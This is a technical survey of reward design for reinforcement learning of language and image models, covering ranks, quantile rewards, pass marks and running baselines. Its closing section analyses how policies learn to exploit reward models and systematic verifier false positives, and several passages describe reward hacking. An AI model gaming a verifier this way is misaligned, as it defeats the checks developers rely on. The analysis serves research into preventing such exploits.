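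Comparing every pair of responses takes longer than scoring each one individually. Wang and colleagues' reward computation rose from 5 seconds per training step with individual scores to 22 seconds with win rates for groups of 16, and from 3 seconds to 7 for groups of eight. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons by splitting the group into random pairs, so that each response is compared with only one other. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour responses in a particular position, and the update excludes pairs with conflicting verdicts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, run knockout tournaments, which need seven comparisons for eight responses. Each win earns a point, and the tournament can be repeated with a new draw.

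### What an order leaves out

Suppose a judge marks answers out of 100, and a weak and a strong policy each write eight answers to the same prompt.

| Rank | Weak policy: score | Group-normalised advantage | Strong policy: score | Group-normalised advantage | Rank-based advantage, either policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.45 | 97 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 96 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.05 | 95 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
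| 4 | 6 | −0.15 | 94 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.35 | 93 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 4 | −0.55 | 92 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.75 | 91 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.95 | 90 | −1.53 | −1.53 |

Ranks discard the margins between answers. The weak policy's best answer scored more than twice as much as any other, but its rank-based advantage is only modestly larger than the runner-up's. This discards useful information if the score of 19 reflects a real breakthrough, but limits the distortion if it is a scoring error. With the original scores, this outlier raises the mean so far that the fourth-best answer gets a negative advantage. Niu and colleagues argue that reward models are prone to such outliers because widening the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer lowers their training loss, however wide the gap already is.

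Another argument for ranks is that they protect against drifting score scales. GRPO's normalisation already cancels drift that shifts or stretches all the scores in a group equally, but ranks also protect against uneven distortion, such as a judge's scores bunching near the top of the scale.

Ranks also discard how good the answers are overall, so the best of eight bad answers gets the same advantage, 1.53, as the best of eight good ones. Group normalisation discards this too, but with a right-or-wrong checker, eight failures get equal scores and produce no update. Reinforcing the least bad answer can help a policy improve when its early attempts are all poor. It is harmful if the judge ranks failures more by length or polish than by merit, because that ranking affects the update as much as a ranking of good answers would.

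The average win rate in a group is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The weak policy's average score is 6.75 and the strong policy's is 93.5, but their average win rates are the same. A plot of the average reward during training is therefore flat whether the policy improves or collapses. *Tournament-GRPO* uses rewards that are relative in the same way, so it judges progress only by separate evaluations.

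Training can still improve the policy when the average reward is constant. Each win for one response is a loss for another in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues' result on group-dependent rewards implies that subtracting the group mean gives a negative weight to a response's effect on the others' rewards, so the gain and the loss add up instead of cancelling. With mean-centred advantages, the expected update raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. But if the judge's preferences are cyclic, the policy could keep beating its recent versions without improving.

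### Combining ranks with a checker

Converting a right-or-wrong checker's verdicts to ranks with ties changes nothing under standard GRPO, which normalises any two distinct values to the same advantages. RLRR's version for checkable tasks therefore adds a second source of order. If $c_i$ is the checker's verdict, 0 or 1, the reward is

$$s_i=c_i+\tau\tanh\!\left(\frac{K}{r_i}-1\right),\qquad \tau=0.1.$$

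Correct responses always rank above incorrect ones. Among correct responses, shorter ones rank higher, in steps of 2,048 tokens, and the ranking model orders those of similar length. The bonus is at most 0.1, so it cannot outweigh correctness.

When all eight answers are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\tau$, so without clipping the advantages would run from 1.12 for the best answer to −1.58 for the worst. RLRR prevents this by clipping advantages so that a wrong answer's cannot exceed 0.001 and a correct answer's cannot fall below −0.001. Clipping reduces the top four advantages to 0.001 and leaves the bottom four negative, so this form of RLRR barely reinforces the best answers in an all-wrong group.

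Niu and colleagues trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on about 16,000 mathematics and logic problems, with extra problems for the larger model. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4 with GRPO and 55.4 with RLRR. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9 with GRPO, 65.9 with RLRR, and 64.2 with DAPO, which discards groups in which every response gets the same reward. On two logic-puzzle benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 12.5 with GRPO and 24.8 with RLRR.

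The quality of the ranking explains only part of these gains. In a test on four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3 and RLRR 38.0, but a version of RLRR that randomly ordered the answers within the correct and wrong sets still averaged 37.5. The clipping rule is a likely reason, because averaged over random orders, it gives every answer in an all-correct group a positive advantage and every answer in an all-wrong group a negative one. These groups therefore provide information about correctness even when the ranking is random. The benefit also depended on group size. RLRR led GRPO by one point with groups of eight, but both averaged 55.4 with groups of 16, where the answers in a group are less likely to all receive the same reward.

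Niu and colleagues also tried replacing the group mean with a fixed baseline (0.5 for GRPO and 1 for RLRR), which would fully restore the absolute level of the rewards. Training became less stable, and accuracy declined in the later stages.

### The illusory advantage

Wang and colleagues argue for win rates because a reward model can give similar images nearly identical scores. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of these scores then gives the images advantages as large as those in a group with real differences in quality. If the small gaps are mostly noise or bias, training pushes the policy just as strongly towards whatever feature happened to raise the score. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and say it causes reward hacking, in which the score rises while the images get worse.

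The evidence comes from training FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated from about step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered, so its earlier failure fits the argument, although two reward models are a small sample.

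Pref-GRPO showed neither problem. It scored 69.46 on UniGenBench, the team's own test of how well images match their prompts. Training on UnifiedReward's scores gave 63.62, and the original model scored 61.30. Randomly flipping 10% of the pairwise verdicts during training lowered Pref-GRPO's score only to 67.92.

The proposed mechanism does not fully explain this improvement, because Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. If eight images were equally good and each verdict were a coin flip, the win rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent ordering. The noisy group would therefore get a smaller update with mean-centring alone, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) even present amplifying small score differences as a strength of their rank-based method, arguing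 that reward models order responses more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. The benefit of comparisons must therefore have another source, such as more accurate verdicts or the smaller influence of outliers.

In one test, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the judge but converted its scores into win rates, which isolates the effect of converting to ranks. Niu and colleagues ran an equivalent test on language models, training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended writing with two existing reward models.

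| Task and reward model | Trained on scores | Same scores as ranks | Trained with a model that compares responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 64.32 | 69.46 |
| Writing, Skywork | 72.88 | 73.64 | 81.33 |
| Writing, URM | 73.12 | 74.71 | 81.33 |

In all three cases the conversion helped a little, and switching to a model that compares several responses helped much more. For images, the conversion accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8-point gain, though Wang and colleagues report that it also greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. The comparing models were trained differently from the scoring models, so the last column does not isolate the effect of comparing responses side by side.

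The illusory advantage cannot arise in language model training with a strict right-or-wrong checker, because the two possible scores always differ by 1. It depends on scores clustering together, which does happen with graded scores. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a chat model, scoring responses one at a time compressed each group's scores into about a quarter of the reward range, and pairwise verdicts worked better. The first version of Beam's recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. This shows that this kind of collapse also occurs in language models, but not that small standard deviations cause it.

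*Tournament-GRPO* offers a closer test because it keeps the judge fixed. It trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write research reports, with a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family as the judge. After two epochs, the model trained on pairwise win rates scored 50.57 overall. GRPO reached 41.20 when the judge scored each item of a marking guide separately, and 32.14 when the judge gave each report a single score, about the same as the untrained model's 32.13.

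However, GDPO, a variant that normalises each component of the reward separately, reached 50.71 with absolute scores. Much of GRPO's deficit may therefore come from how it combined the scores. The tournament settings ranged from 46.04 to 55.09, and each result comes from a single run. The judge used in training also marked the final reports, so some of the gains may be specific to that judge.

Choi and colleagues also keep the reward model fixed. Their method, GOPO, sorts the reward model's scores and assigns evenly spaced advantages from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, and used GPT-5 to compare GOPO's responses with GRPO's at equal training steps. GOPO won between 50% and 60% of the comparisons at most checkpoints and reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. But for groups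 of eight, GOPO's advantages are typically 31% larger than GRPO's, which makes the KL penalty weaker relative to them. Choi and colleagues link the larger updates to faster drift from the reference model, so part of the speed-up may not come from using ranks.

### Ranking against a fixed reference model

A response can instead be ranked against answers from a frozen model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Its reward is then the share of the reference model's answers that it equals or beats:

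$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big].$$

This quantile reward depends on a response's rank among the reference model's scores, but not on the other responses in the group, so it is an absolute reward. If the reference model's scores in the earlier example were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the weak policy's answers would have quantiles between 0.02 and 0.19 and the strong policy's between 0.90 and 0.97, so the average reward would now rise as the policy improves.

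Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same quantity in *InfAlign*, counting a tie as half a win, and call it the calibrated reward. They prove that increasing transformations of the scores don't change it, so it resists distorted scales as within-group ranks do. They also prove that, if there are no ties, the rewards of the reference model's answers are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, which puts prompts on a common scale.

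In practice, the reward is estimated from a finite sample. Balashankar and colleagues generated 100 reference answers per prompt before training with PPO. By their error bound, that is enough to keep every estimate for a prompt within 0.14 of its true value with 95% probability. At the same distance from the reference model, the trained model had about the same win rate as one trained with GRPO, without sampling a new group for each prompt during training.

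Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, had a further reason to use quantiles. The policy that maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

but the normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. For normally distributed rewards and $\beta=0.1$, they calculate that a usable estimate would need about $10^{40}$ samples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers, avoids the problem because $Z$ cancels when it compares two answers to the same prompt. The price is a smaller version of the best-of-a-bad-group problem: DPO favours one of two bad answers and disfavours one of two good ones.

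With uniformly distributed quantiles as the reward, $Z=\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ on every prompt. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) can therefore give each response its own target,

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z,$$

and train the policy to match it by minimising the squared error. With $\beta=0.1$, the target for a response that beats all the reference answers is ten times its original probability, and the target for a median response is about a fifteenth. The break-even point is a quantile of 0.77. In the example, QRPO would make all eight of the weak policy's answers less likely than under the reference model and all eight of the strong policy's more likely.

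Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and similar methods, but not with GRPO. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% before training. In chat, QRPO was usually first or tied for first, often by a small margin. It used few reference answers, with only one per prompt on one of the two chat datasets. With a single reference answer, the reward is 1 if the response scores at least as well as that answer and 0 otherwise. Beam's pairwise verdicts are similar, since its judge compares each response with an anchor response instead of with the rest of the group.

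How informative the scale is depends on the reference model. If the reference model always fails on a prompt, a response that also fails, but is slightly better, still gets a quantile near 1. Once the policy improves enough that its responses beat every stored reference answer, they all get a reward of 1, and the reward no longer distinguishes between them. Newer reference answers would restore the differences but also change what a given reward means.

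## Fixed thresholds and absolute reward scales

The simplest fixed standard is a pass mark $c$, which converts each response's score $s(x,y)$ into a reward of 1 or 0:

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf 1[s(x,y)\ge c].$$

If a response earns a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed pass mark and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability that the response passes. A right-or-wrong checker already works this way. The choice of pass mark matters for graded scores, such as a judge's rating out of 100 or the share of tests that a program passes.

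### What a pass mark rewards

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the policy writes eight answers to one prompt. The table shows the advantages under three schemes, none of which divides by the standard deviation.

| Score | Pass or fail, minus group mean | Score, minus group mean | Score, minus pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.75 | 34 | 12 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 26 | 4 |
| 55 | −0.25 | 17 | −5 |
| 48 | −0.25 | 10 | −12 |
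| 30 | −0.25 | −8 | −30 |
| 20 | −0.25 | −18 | −40 |
| 10 | −0.25 | −28 | −50 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −33 | −55 |

Subtracting the group mean never changes the order of the answers. With pass-or-fail rewards, it also can't give a failing answer a positive advantage, because the mean is never below 0. With graded scores, however, a failing answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the mean. The mean here is 38, so the answers scoring 55 and 48 get positive advantages although both fail. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that this is common early in training and on hard tasks, where most answers fail and the mean is low, and argues that a failed response should never get a positive learning signal. Defining the reward as the score minus 60 would not help, because subtracting the mean cancels the 60.

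Using the pass mark as the baseline, as in the last column, makes every failure's advantage negative. It doesn't change the expected update, because the baseline is constant, so the last two columns move the policy in the same direction on average. In the last column, the optimiser pushes the answer scoring 5 down eleven times as hard as the one scoring 55. Probabilities must sum to one, so the better failure tends to gain probability from the worse one. A policy trained on graded scores therefore learns to produce better failures whichever constant the program subtracts. To prevent this, the reward has to be the same for every score below the pass mark.

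As with ranks, rewarding better failures can be useful. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes training a model to formulate operations research problems for an optimisation solver, with failures scored in tiers by how they failed. In this task, code that runs is a step towards a correct answer, and formulations that run can get a positive advantage even when every answer in the group is wrong. Responses that the system cannot grade, such as those that time out after 120 seconds, do not count towards the group mean. Combining tiered scores with this exclusion gave better results, both on single attempts and on the chance of finding a solution in several attempts.

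The reverse problem arises when a reward adds other terms to correctness. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can then get a negative advantage. With Mistral's reward scheme, for example, this happens when one correct answer misses the language bonus and the other seven answers are correct and earn it.

In the example, the answers scoring 72 and 64 get the same advantage because both pass, so the policy gains nothing by making a passing answer longer or more flattering to the judge. The pass mark therefore removes the pressure to inflate scores above it, where they may be least reliable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model's predicted chance that an answer beats a reference answer with the verdicts of a separate judge. The two agreed at first but diverged once the predicted chance exceeded about 0.8.

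The policy also gets no more reward for an answer that scores 90 than for one that scores 61. Training still rewards tricks near the pass mark, because one that raises a score from 55 to 60 earns the full reward.

The group would produce no update if the pass mark were 75, because none of the eight answers would pass, or if it were 5, because all of them would. If a new version of the judge gave every answer ten more points, three answers would pass instead of two, but advantages based on the scores minus their mean would not change. A pass mark therefore needs a stable scale and a level that the policy sometimes reaches, and that level rises as the policy improves.

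### Training only on accepted responses

A threshold can also act as a filter. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the policy generates several responses per prompt, the training program discards those below the threshold, and the optimiser makes the rest more likely. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) repeats this with fresh responses from the current policy, maximising

$$\sum_{(x,y)\ \text{accepted}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

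The gradient of this sum weights accepted responses by 1 and rejected ones by 0. RAFT is therefore REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards and no baseline, and its first step on a batch has the same expected direction as one with mean-centred advantages. The two methods differ in their noise and in any further steps on the same batch.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with other methods on mathematics problems, using four responses per prompt. Its RAFT++ variant adds PPO's clipping and a correction for responses from an earlier version of the policy. Its version of REINFORCE uses rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

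| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models despite learning only from correct answers. It improved faster at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then its entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, had fallen much further than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help mainly by keeping the policy exploring. Raising the upper clipping limit kept RAFT++'s entropy higher and improved its later results.

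Reinforce-Rej is a version of REINFORCE that drops prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. Xiong and colleagues based it on an ablation with the Llama model. Removing the all-wrong prompts greatly improved REINFORCE, removing the all-right ones did little, and dividing by the standard deviation added little more. They infer that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring all-wrong prompts.

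The ablation does not fully support this. Subtracting the group mean also gives all-wrong prompts zero weight, yet the variant that did only this was no better than plain REINFORCE. Nor do all-wrong groups push the policy the wrong way on average. Leaving aside Xiong and colleagues' averaging over response length, the expected update per response with rewards of +1 and −1 is $2\nabla_\theta\,p$, and after removing both kinds of group it is

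$$\big[2-p^{K-1}-(1-p)^{K-1}\big]\nabla_\theta\,p.$$

The all-wrong groups contribute $(1-p)^{K-1}\nabla_\theta\,p$ to the expected update, which raises the success rate. Any harm they cause must therefore come from noise or from repeated steps on the same batch. Removing them also shrinks the expected update, especially on hard prompts. With four responses per prompt, the filter cuts it by 43% at a success rate of 5% and by 12.5% at 50%.

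Filtering requires the most samples on hard prompts. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that a policy that rarely succeeds needs many samples to produce one acceptable response. If its success rate is $p$, it needs $1/p$ samples on average, or 100 when $p$ is 1%.

### Rewards that flatten above a reference

A single threshold for all prompts makes little sense when the reward model $r$ is trained on human comparisons. Such a model usually assumes that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ with probability $S(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $S(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. This probability depends only on the difference between scores on the same prompt, so a score of 3 can be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. A threshold has to be set for each prompt from reference answers to that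 prompt.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response with score $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and use the log-probability of this as the reward:

$$u(x,y)=\log S\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Well below the reference, the transformed reward $u$ rises about one point for every point of the raw score $r$. Above the reference, $u$ flattens towards 0. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL penalty weight of 1, training on $r$ multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about 10, while training on $u$ multiplies it by only 1.01.

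For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals as the reference. PPO training on $u$ gave higher win rates than training on raw scores at every distance from the starting model. It also produced fewer of the habits that the reward models overvalued, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

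Both parts of the formula were necessary. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as expected, because the reference is constant for each prompt. The log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 on every prompt did worse than the raw scores. If the reference is too low, the reward flattens before the answers are good, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect.

Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid without the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), averages over $M$ reference answers:

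$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}S\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

This is a smooth version of the quantile reward that uses predicted win probabilities instead of counted wins. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises fastest when the policy's answer scores the same as the reference. One more point of raw score adds 0.23 at that point, but only 0.004 when the answer is already five points ahead.

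Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO for one epoch and compared its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The length-adjusted win rate was 70.8% with PAR, 67.0% with scores rescaled to their running minimum and maximum, 47.6% with the log-sigmoid reward, and 0.1% with raw scores. One reference answer worked about as well as ten, but applying the sigmoid without a reference worked much worse.

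Bounding the reward was not enough by itself. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave a win rate of 0.0%, probably because the clipping range moves up as the policy's scores rise, so the policy never reaches a lasting ceiling. Capping the raw score at a fixed value helped. Min–max rescaling, whose limits also move, performed worse in a second epoch, while PAR's performance stayed steady.

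PAR made less difference under GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the win rate ended near 62% with PAR and 52% without it. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO having no value model for large rewards to destabilise.

Dividing by the standard deviation may be another reason. Suppose eight answers are between 5.0 and 5.7 points ahead of the reference, in steps of 0.1. The sigmoid shrinks the best answer's mean-centred advantage from 0.35 to 0.0015, which would nearly halt the update. But dividing by the group's standard deviation raises that advantage to 1.38, compared with 1.53 for the raw scores, so group normalisation undoes most of the flattening. A hard pass mark avoids this, because answers that all pass have exactly equal rewards.

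### Baselines that outlast the group

A method can also keep an absolute reference in the baseline instead of the reward. It then compares a response's reward with an estimate built up over earlier training steps, so it needs only one response per prompt.

PPO's value model is the most general version because it can estimate the expected reward on prompts it has never seen. Most PPO implementations use its predictions as a baseline and also use its predictions at later tokens in place of part of the actual reward. Errors in the baseline only add noise, but errors in the predictions that replace reward can bias the update. In Fu and colleagues' settings, the final reward has a direct weight of only about 0.5% for a token 100 positions before the end of a response, so the rest of the information about the outcome has to come through the value model. When raw scores grew large during training,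 the value model's loss became large and unstable, and bounding the reward prevented this.

Using the group mean avoids these problems, and it did not reduce accuracy in Xiong and colleagues' comparison, where GRPO beat PPO by 3.8 points on the Qwen model and 1.5 on the Llama model. PPO did not consistently beat even REINFORCE without a baseline.

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, replace the value model with one stored number per prompt, a running estimate $\hat v(x)$ of the policy's success rate. After each new response, the estimate moves part of the way towards the reward:

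$$\hat v(x)\leftarrow \hat v(x)+\eta\,\big(r-\hat v(x)\big),\qquad \eta=\frac{1}{\rho N+1}.$$

Here $N$ is the effective number of past observations, and $\rho$ discounts them. $\rho$ is smaller the more the policy has changed since the prompt last came up in training, but limits on $\rho$ keep the estimate's memory between about 8 and 25 observations. If the estimate is 0.40 and the memory is at its shortest, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.60 and raises the estimate to 0.475. The advantage uses the old estimate, which doesn't depend on the new response, so the baseline proof applies exactly. The method then normalises advantages over the whole batch.

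Xu and Ding trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics and let it run Python code. On five benchmarks, the most common of 32 answers was correct 63.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. The average accuracy of single answers was nearly the same, at 56.0% compared with 55.7% for GRPO.

In smaller ablations on one benchmark, removing the running estimate sharply reduced accuracy. Skipping the eight samples per prompt used to initialize the estimate made early training unstable and lowered the final score. The method also beat A*-PO, which computes a fixed baseline before training. Xu and Ding suggest that this baseline became less accurate as the policy learned to use tools and diverged from the initial policy.

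These ablations show that a method with one response per prompt needs a good baseline, but not that this baseline is better than a group mean. In the comparison with GRPO, the new method also used a different normalisation and favoured prompts with success rates near one half. Each of its batches contained 2,048 prompts with one response each, instead of 256 prompts with eight.

Xu and Ding estimate that using the mean of eight responses as the baseline, instead of the true success rate, raises the variance of the undivided advantage by only 12.5%. Their formula gives an increase of 11% for a running estimate with a memory of 8 observations and 4% for one with a memory of 25. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that training with the group mean asymptotically matches training with an oracle that knows the policy's true expected reward on each prompt, so a better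 baseline can add little when groups are large.

The stronger case for a running estimate is practical. GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group, which is slow when the policy uses tools and response times vary widely. In Xu and Ding's simulation, collecting 24 responses took 486 seconds with groups and 112 seconds without them. But the faster scheme uses the first 24 of 48 responses to finish, so it would under-represent slow responses unless it included the unfinished ones later. A running estimate also works when there is no group. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) uses one for a training stage that keeps only one selected segment per problem.

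Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, keep statistics for kinds of user instead of prompts. They sort users into clusters and compare each reward $R_i$ with the mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of all rewards so far in the user's cluster $p$. The resulting advantage is related to GRPO's by

$$\frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}=\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,\hat A_i+\frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p},$$

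where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the group's own mean and standard deviation and $\hat A_i$ is the group-normalised advantage. The last term restores the group's overall level. If a cluster's responses succeed 30% of the time, every response in an all-wrong group gets −0.65 and every response in an all-right group gets +1.53, where GRPO gives zero.

The paper's stated aim is to stop GRPO from favouring some users' preferences over others'. In its example, clusters with success rates of 10%, 50% and 90% have average absolute advantages of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6 under GRPO. But normalising by each cluster's statistics gives the same three numbers if all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. The methods differ only when groups are small or when success rates vary within a cluster. Even then, the prompt's overall reward level, which GRPO removes and cluster normalisation restores, mostly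 cancels on average within each prompt, as any baseline does. The remaining difference is in how prompts are weighted, because all prompts in a cluster now share one divisor.

The main test was to predict which of several films a user watched next, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% |
| Current batch's statistics for each cluster | 73.7% |
| Past rewards, one cluster | 73.0% |
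| Past rewards, ten random clusters | 72.0% |
| Past rewards, ten real clusters | 75.7% |

Real clusters account for most of the gain. Random clusters should perform almost the same as a single cluster, so the one-point gap between those two rows is a rough estimate of the noise. That gap is nearly as large as the single cluster's lead over GRPO. Using 50 clusters reduced accuracy to 74.1% and widened the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters from 11 points to 27, probably because some clusters had too few rewards for reliable statistics. The method also assumes that preferences within a cluster stay the same. Its averages weight old and new rewards equally, so they would adjust slowly if users' tastes changed, and they also lag behind the policy as it improves.

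## How flaws in a verifier become learned exploits

The methods described so far all reward the policy for responses the verifier accepts, so the policy also learns from the verifier's mistakes. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly produce false negatives. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. Language models used as judges more often produce false positives. On one mathematics benchmark, such a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

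Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from verifier errors depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce them than on how often they occur. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property, such as the response's format or a particular word. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

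### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong response with the same probability, the false-positive rate (FPR), and rejects every correct one with the same probability, the false-negative rate (FNR). If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=p\,(1-\text{FNR})+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}=\text{FPR}+J\,p,\qquad J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}.$$

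The first term is a constant, so the gradient is $J\,\nabla_\theta\,p$. Random errors therefore shrink the expected update but leave its direction unchanged as long as $J$ is positive.

Calculating the advantages gives the same result. If a policy is right 15% of the time and a verifier accepts all correct answers and a random 10% of wrong ones, the verifier accepts 23.5% of responses. In a very large group, a correct response then has a mean-centred advantage of 0.765 and a wrong one averages −0.135, a gap of 0.9, which equals $J$. The false-positive rate raises the group mean along with the individual rewards, so subtracting the mean cancels it.

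$J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that under GRPO the gap becomes $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In their idealised model, a policy with any initial chance of success eventually becomes fully correct if $J>0$, drifts if $J=0$ and becomes fully wrong if $J<0$. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems with artificially flipped rewards and found the predicted change of direction at $J=0$.

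With a limited training budget, slower learning still lowers final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, final accuracy at $J=0.3$ was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. Dividing by $\sigma$ may contribute to the difference between the two kinds of error. Suppose $J=0.7$ and the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time. If all the errors are false positives, the verifier accepts 33.5% of responses and $J/\sigma$ is 1.48. If they are all false negatives, it accepts 3.5% and $J/\sigma$ is 3.81. Without the division, the expected update is $0.7\,\nabla_\theta\,p$ in both cases, although false positives still make it noisier. On easy prompts, $J/\sigma$ is instead larger when the errors are false positives.

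Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment covered by the survey, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with PPO scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards on 40% of the questions were inverted, and 75.9% when none were. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model collapsed when only 30% were inverted. That error rate corresponds to $J=0.4$, which should only have slowed its learning, so $J$ does not capture everything that matters in practice.

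### When the error depends on the response

Now let the chance of a false positive depend on the response, and call it $f(y)$. If there are no false negatives, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\nabla_\theta\,p+\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} f(y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

If $f$ is the same for every wrong response, the sum equals $-f\,\nabla_\theta\,p$, which gives the previous result. Otherwise, the sum also shifts probability toward the wrong responses that the verifier accepts most often. In a large group, the average mean-centred advantage of any response is its chance of acceptance minus the group's acceptance rate. Training therefore reinforces a wrong response whenever the verifier accepts it more often than the policy's average response.

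Suppose again that 15% of responses are correct. Another 5% share some behaviour that is always wrong and always accepted, and the verifier rejects the remaining 80%. This verifier accepts only 5.9% of wrong responses, so $J=0.94$, which is better than the 0.9 of the random example. But the overall acceptance rate is 20%, so each exploit has an advantage of 0.8 and is reinforced as much as a correct response. As the exploit spreads, the false-positive rate rises, so the initial $J$ no longer describes the verifier. If every response comes to use the exploit, all rewards are 1 and all advantages are 0, so the rewards provide no gradient to move the policy back.

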